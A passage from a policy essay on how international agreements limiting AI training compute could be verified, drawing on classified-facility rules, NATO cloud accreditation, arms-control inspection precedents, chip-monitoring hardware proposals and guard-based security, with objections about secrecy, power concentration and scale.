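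NATO's approval of Amazon in September 2026 is a better precedent for sharing inspections. The approval covers NATO Restricted, the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Spain's National Cryptologic Center assessed Amazon's services against a NATO security directive, and that NATO approved the findings and made them available to all its members. Customers can now build systems for NATO Restricted information in any of Amazon's 15 regions in NATO countries, though each government still runs its own accreditation process. According to AWS, Portugal's security office has also certified Amazon's European regions at Portugal's own Restricted level.

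A group of chip-exporting countries could similarly let one member do the technical work for the rest. But the Spanish assessors were checking whether Amazon could keep information from outsiders, not whether Amazon or its customers obeyed limits on what the computers did. Checking for compliance with those limits would require a different inspection, which would be less welcome.

The closest thing to a US rule for foreign inspectors is a chapter on allied staff that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center added to its SCIF specifications in 2021. It applies only to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence with the United States for decades. Their officers need clearances equivalent to Top Secret with access to certain intelligence compartments.

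If everything in a SCIF is releasable to these officers, the accrediting official may let them move around it unescorted. Otherwise, the official tries to separate them from what they may not see, using methods such as card readers that open only certain areas and colored floor tape marking zones for Americans only. Other agencies that use the SCIF get 30 days' notice, and an American officer is responsible for making sure each visitor sees only what they are allowed to.

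The rules are stricter for liaison officers, who answer to their own governments, than for allied staff who work under American supervision. A liaison officer must always be escorted in areas with information that allies may not see. A foreign inspector would be more like the liaison officer, since an inspector who took orders from the host would be of little use.

The United States could therefore let a British inspector into a hall that held only governed chips without changing much, and Britain could presumably do the same in return. A country such as the United Arab Emirates has no such arrangement with the United States, so the two governments would have to negotiate access from scratch.

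Some checks don't require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections, including walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. It also proposes measuring how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server nearby. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometers from the server.

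The timing test works only if the response must come from the chip being checked. If someone extracted that chip's secret key, another machine near the server could respond while the chip ran in a different country. A host might also fake a video. An auditor could make both tricks harder by asking staff to unplug a specific chip on camera and checking that its responses stopped.

### Why rivals can't use a classified region

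If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would suspect the other's government of helping companies cheat and the other's inspectors of spying. A classified region protects well against spying, but it does a poor job of reassuring the other country that the host government isn't helping companies cheat.

A Chinese inspector couldn't get the clearance that official SCIF inspectors need, but might get in under escort, as uncleared repair workers do. Staff would have to hide anything classified during the visit, and the inspector would need special approval to bring a camera or other recording equipment. The inspector would see rows of closed racks and learn very little.

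The region's other defenses would also hinder verification. Shielding against eavesdroppers blocks signals that a verifier might want to measure from outside. Encryption hides the traffic on the fiber lines, and providers keep the data centers' addresses secret.

The easiest solution is to keep governed chips out of classified buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. The 1991 START arms control treaty used the same idea when it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from basing long-range missiles at space-launch sites, which made both easier to monitor.

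### What arms control does instead

Arms inspectors often work at sites where the host has secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this through managed access. Before inspectors enter a building, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of opening all of them, and it may limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that it complies.

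A data center could use similar rules. Staff would cover labels and screens, and inspectors would count racks and compare a random sample of serial numbers with a declared list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Under its proposal, inspectors might protect trade secrets by examining only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Managed access has been tested less than its long history suggests, though. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, the short-notice kind meant for suspected cheating.

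The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is another precedent. For 13 years, American inspectors lived near a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived near one in Utah. Both groups checked what came out of the gates without touring the production lines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the treaty also used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. No equivalent instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous, so a treaty would probably have to limit things that inspectors can measure, such as chips and computing operations.

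Each side also has to trust the instruments. The host fears that a detector contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a false result. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that both sides agree on a simple, published design. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what the rest could transmit. If inspectors brought ten devices, one of them rigged, and the host dismantled five, it would have an even chance of opening the rigged one. If all ten were rigged, it would be certain to open one. In either case, its technicians would still have to recognize the tampering.

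Seals and cameras let inspectors monitor a site while they are away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long used metal seals with unique scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches before use and check them against the photographs after removing the seal. The agency also puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses such tools one by one as possible models for AI.

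Inspectors have to own their monitoring equipment, because recordings from the host's cameras would prove little. But owning the equipment doesn't stop the host from removing it. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency knew immediately that it had lost this coverage, but it had no guards to stop the removal.

### What the recent proposals ask of a data center

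The draft superintelligence treaty has some of the strictest requirements. Within 120 days, countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into sites they had declared to an international body. They would report the chips' locations and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction, similar to how classified regions already treat failed drives. Large data centers could remain privately owned and keep running permitted work.

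Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a site uses its chips. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors for things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each method should eventually be able to catch a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

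Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster," a small data center that both sides secure, to check a company's records without taking them away. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers. The inspected side would control the space around them, block radio signals and search people on their way out. It could then let the computers test its models and data without giving the inspectors a copy.

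SCIF construction could be most useful to rivals here. A shielded room with few cables and one guarded door stops secrets from leaving, whoever owns the computers inside. The inspected state would get the secure shell it wants while the inspectors kept control of the machines. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a mutually verified data center, possibly on neutral ground, with special monitoring hardware installed at the other sites.

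*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for monitoring hardware that does much the same job as the inspectors at the missile plants' gates. Devices on every line into and out of a cluster calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and send it to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data itself. Inspectors can later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

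Passive splitters in the fiber let each side watch what the device sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other could have rigged. The design depends on a well-controlled building, because a hidden cable or radio would bypass it. SCIF rules requiring staff to account for every communications cable would help. The device can't stop secret work inside the cluster, but it makes the results hard to take out through the monitored lines.

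*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the draft treaty and the plans by Baker's and Harack's teams. Seven call for on-site inspectors, six for challenge inspections and five for tamper-proof cameras. Five would restrict how fast chips or clusters can exchange data. An ordinary classified region offers none of these to a foreign government.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing couldn't be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

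### Guards in place of tamper-proof chips

AI chips could also help enforce the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which can monitor and report on everything the chip sends or receives. If someone tries to open the box, it erases its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

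Such boxes aren't ready. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), engineers haven't extensively tested existing protections on the high-performance chips used for AI training. These chips also produce a lot of heat, so a box has to let it out without giving an attacker a way in. Even simpler security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 flaws found in 2024 in the systems Intel and AMD use to protect data and software on their processors.

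A guarded building can do part of the box's work, because the box then has to hold out only until someone stops the attacker:

Time the box must hold = time until someone notices + time until someone intervenes

The table applies this to four sites. The times are illustrative, apart from the 15-minute alarm response in the SCIF rules.

| Site | Time until someone notices | Time until someone intervenes | What the box must withstand |
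|---|---|---|---|
| Guards independent of the operator, with working alarms | Seconds | 15 minutes | Hand tools for 15 minutes |
| Friendly host, inspectors visit monthly | Up to a month | A day | A workshop for a month |
| Hostile host, inspectors' cameras send live video | Seconds | Months of diplomacy, if ever | A state laboratory for months |
| Hostile host, no inspections | Perhaps never | Perhaps never | A state laboratory for the chip's whole life |

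At the site with independent guards, even a modest box might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The draft superintelligence treaty relies on this substitution. Its commentary treats gathering chips into monitored sites as the only feasible option for now, other than destroying them, and estimates that secure chip features would take two to five years to develop.

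Guarding chips may also be cheaper than replacing them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s because of a security flaw could cost $120 billion. Those chips would fill 80 halls like the one in the cost example. In that example's middle case, a secure building and five years of extra staff cost $250 million per hall, or $20 billion for all 80. The comparison is rough, because the $250 million is for a classified hall without inspectors' equipment, and owners would eventually replace the chips anyway. But it suggests that a government in a hurry should start by securing the buildings.

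Even loyal guards leave two gaps. An attacker can buy the same type of chip elsewhere and spend a year finding its weakness in a laboratory, so that they need only a few minutes with the guarded one. Guards also can't stop an attack over the network.

Data-center security can't replace tamper protection in the chips when the host is the attacker. The host's guards would keep inspectors out while its technicians opened the hardware enclosures. Cameras could still raise the alarm, but nobody on site would respond.

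One option is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new license from the other parties to the treaty. If licenses lasted 30 days, a government that seized the 50,000-chip hall just after a renewal could still carry out more than 100 times the computing that the draft treaty allows for one training run. Shorter licenses would reduce that amount, but the scheme works only if a state laboratory can't bypass the license check. A treaty between rivals therefore needs chips that are much more tamper-resistant than a domestic license does, even if the buildings are identical.

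### Objections

Critics could argue that a regime built for secrecy makes violations easier to hide. Staff in a classified region can go to prison for revealing what they know, which would discourage whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular, confidential contact with inspectors and limiting the questions to an agreed list. Harack argues more generally in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

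That is a reasonable answer for commercial clusters, but states will probably want to exempt military and intelligence ones, and the exemption could be large. At the power per chip used in the cost example, Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity would support about 650,000 chips, although some of it will be unclassified. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals assuming that a treaty might have to cover even such sensitive uses. Better hardware can't settle whether any major power would accept that, because the question is political.

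Another objection is that government control of the largest AI clusters would concentrate power. In response, the commentary on the draft superintelligence treaty argues that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology. It suggests international control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

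A government that posts guards at every large cluster could seize them all, which makes the comparison with ten people in control less reassuring. International licenses would help here too, because the seized chips would eventually stop working. But the licenses would also let foreign governments shut down a country's data centers, so states may resist them with good reason.

Guards and inspectors can also cover only so many sites. According to the commentary, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If all of them were in halls of 50,000 chips, inspectors would have about 400 sites to cover, which seems manageable. If they were in clusters of 1,000, there would be about 20,000 sites.

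Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI, who looked only for large sites, had located facilities holding 15 percent of the chips. Epoch traced many more to their owners, but hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 12 days.
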